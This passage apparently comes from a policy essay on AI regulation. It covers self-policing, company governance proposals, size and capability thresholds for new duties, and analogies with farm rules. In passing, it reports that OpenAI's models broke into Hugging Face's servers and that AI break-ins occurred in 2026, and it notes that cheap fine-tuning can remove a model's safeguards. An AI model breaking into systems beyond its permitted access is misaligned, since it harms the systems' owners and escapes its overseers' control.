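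The better argument for self-policing is that laws on AI go out of date quickly. As Johnson's remark about the House proposals illustrates, a statute that named particular tests could be out of date before it took effect. David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, sees the speed of AI development as a reason to legislate. He told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that new generations of models arrive within weeks, that serious safety problems are close, and that the accord is "no substitute for hard law". A law could avoid some of the difficulty by requiring developers to meet a standard that experts update, as the Washington and New York bills would.

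OpenAI's record gives some support to Robinson. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that the company ignored concerns its staff raised about the security of its models, months before those models broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI has far more money for safety than any startup. If commercial pressure can lead OpenAI to ignore warnings, a startup with six months of cash is unlikely to police itself reliably. But the startup's models may be less capable, so its failures could do less damage.

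### Who would write the rules

OpenAI has said it is working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body for AI. The idea comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who wants an organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. It would test the most powerful systems before their release, and Hassabis expects the industry to provide most of the funding. The companies have not agreed on how to proceed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

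The large companies also disagree about what the government should do. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of five of them. Most of the proposals concern frontier models, but some could affect smaller developers indirectly.

| Company | What it proposes | Possible effect on smaller developers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency that can test frontier models and block dangerous ones | Little, unless they train a frontier model |
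| Google | An industry-funded body under government supervision, to which developers certify models that are "significantly more capable" | Large if each model is compared with the developer's own last one, small if it is compared with the best in the world |
| OpenAI | A central government testing body, and state laws that require independent audits, public safety frameworks and incident reports | Heavy costs in any state that didn't exempt them |
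| Microsoft | Licences for models and for the data centres that train them, and duties on companies to know their customers | Cloud companies might have to vet developers who rent computers |
| Meta | No review before release, but early access for the government to partly trained models | Little |

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to large companies writing these standards. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Gomez calls the leading American labs a "cartel" and accuses them of using fear to win control over their competitors. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails and that AI tools can find security flaws in anyone's code, but disputes who writes the rules, who can take part and whose interests the rules protect. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, has also described the big companies' aims as cartel-like, according to Information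 Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026).

Gomez compares the plan with the history of credit ratings. In 1975 the US financial regulator gave official status to three firms that rated bonds, without publishing criteria for other firms to qualify. The companies that issued the bonds paid for the ratings. Twenty-five years later there were still only three official firms, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. Gomez's other example is a 1985 European exemption from competition law. Car makers won it by arguing that they needed control over who could sell and repair cars, because cars were complex and safety-critical.

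The rating agencies are a good warning about the auditors in the White House commitment, because each company will choose its own auditor and presumably pay it. Anthropic's proposal to assign assessors at random would solve part of that problem. The comparison is less convincing as an argument against testing by the new standards body. If the body tested only the most powerful models, its founders would bear most of the cost, and a company with a modest model could carry on as before.

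But such a standard could hurt Cohere even if the company were exempt. Cohere sells to banks, telecommunications companies and defence ministries, which might refuse to buy a model without the body's approval. It would then matter a great deal to Cohere how much a test cost and who sat on the committee that designed it. Small vegetable growers had the same suspicion when the large salad companies proposed a national standard.

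Cohere also has an interest in the outcome, because it competes with the companies it criticises. Its own record is not strong. It met fewer than half of the criteria when researchers scored the signers of the 2023 White House commitments, and it declined to take part in the 2025 transparency index. This suggests that small developers need a say in the standards but not a veto, though it doesn't refute Gomez's argument. Giving startups and independent researchers places on the committee, publishing the criteria for approving auditors and creating a cheap test for small models would address much of the complaint.

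### What company size has to do with harm

A rule that costs every company the same amount will favour large incumbents, which can afford it more easily. Audits would probably burden small AI developers most, as the federal produce rule does small farms, because an auditor has to learn how a model works however many customers it has.

A size threshold spares companies below it the cost of compliance, but can discourage them from growing. Suppose a law applies to AI developers with more than $50 million in yearly revenue and costs each of them $2 million a year. A developer that keeps 20% of its revenue as profit before compliance costs makes $10 million when its revenue is exactly $50 million. If its revenue rises to $55 million, it makes $11 million before compliance costs but only $9 million after them. Its revenue has to reach $60 million before it makes $10 million again.

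Few startups would turn down fast growth to stay below a legal threshold, though some might delay a sale or split the business in two. Lawmakers could weaken this incentive by phasing in duties as a company grows. For example, they could require standard tests at $10 million in revenue, a published safety policy at $50 million and an outside audit at $200 million.

The main objection to exempting small developers is that harm doesn't depend on a company's revenue. A lab of 30 people can train a model that is downloaded millions of times. Fine-tuners need even fewer resources. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^20 operations, or 0.004% of the EU threshold, but may be enough to remove the model's safeguards. If a law counted only the computing that fine-tuners added, it would exempt nearly all of them.

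This objection is weak for most small developers, though it is strong for a few. The great majority of published models get almost no use, and many are too limited to help anyone do serious damage. The AI break-ins that alarmed politicians in 2026 involved very large companies' models. If a rule applied to every developer, most of the effort would go to harmless projects, but a rule based on company size would miss a small lab with a powerful and popular model.

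Lawmakers could instead base a duty on the model, for example by requiring the developer to run a standard set of tests if the model scored above a certain level on dangerous abilities or passed a certain number of downloads. Under the ability threshold, developers would have to do some testing to find out whether the duty applied, although a quick first check could limit this work. Downloads can be counted only after release, when the original developer can no longer fix the copies. A rule that used abilities before release and downloads afterwards would cover more of the dangerous cases than either measure alone.

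### Which farm triggers are present

The farm cases suggest that a visible disaster, independent measurement, a traceable source and large buyers can all help turn a voluntary programme into a binding one. In AI, these conditions are much closer to being met for frontier labs than for smaller developers.

| Trigger | Frontier labs | Smaller developers |
|---|---|---|
| Visible disaster | Yes, the break-ins of 2026 | Nothing with the same political effect |
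| Independent measurement | Partly, once the new auditors start work | Very little |
| Traceable source | Often, when the company runs the model itself | Often for hosted products, rarely for downloaded weights |
| Large companies that want a common standard | Several, though Meta opposes review before release | Some model suppliers and corporate customers |

The July break-in at Hugging Face has already had an effect, as the six companies signed the White House commitment in September. Duball describes the commitment as a stopgap in the absence of federal law. It is too early to rule out stronger measures, since Maryland passed its nutrient law less than a year after the fish kills. A class-action lawsuit against OpenAI over the break-in could also establish who pays when an AI agent acts on its own.

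The auditors may not provide the kind of public measurement that led Fonterra to act in New Zealand. They will report to a board committee at the company that hired them, and the commitment, as reported, does not require them to publish their findings. Even if those findings are just as damning, they might not have the same effect if they stay private.

Smaller developers fall into two groups, depending on whether harm can be traced to their products. If Cedar's hiring tool rejects qualified applicants, the applicants know which employer turned them down, and the employer knows who supplied the tool. If a criminal uses a copy of Birch's model on a private computer, investigators may never learn which model the criminal used. State lawmakers' focus on chatbots and automated decisions fits this difference, since someone can usually identify the product that caused the harm in both cases.

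Suppliers of closed models are the closest equivalent to Fonterra in AI. They have contracts with thousands of startups, their reputation suffers when a customer misuses a model, and they could make a safety test a condition of access within weeks. Publishers of open-weight models have no buyer with comparable power over them. Like Maryland's farmers, they could go years without any new duty and then face a strict one soon after a disaster, written in a hurry and perhaps aimed at the wrong practice.

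Politics could still outweigh all four triggers. In December 2025, Trump signed an order aimed at blocking state AI rules. As with runoff from Iowa's farms, much of the harm from an American company's AI model could fall on people who can't vote where the rules are made. Their own governments can't require the company to change how it trains the model, though the European Union can set conditions for selling it there.
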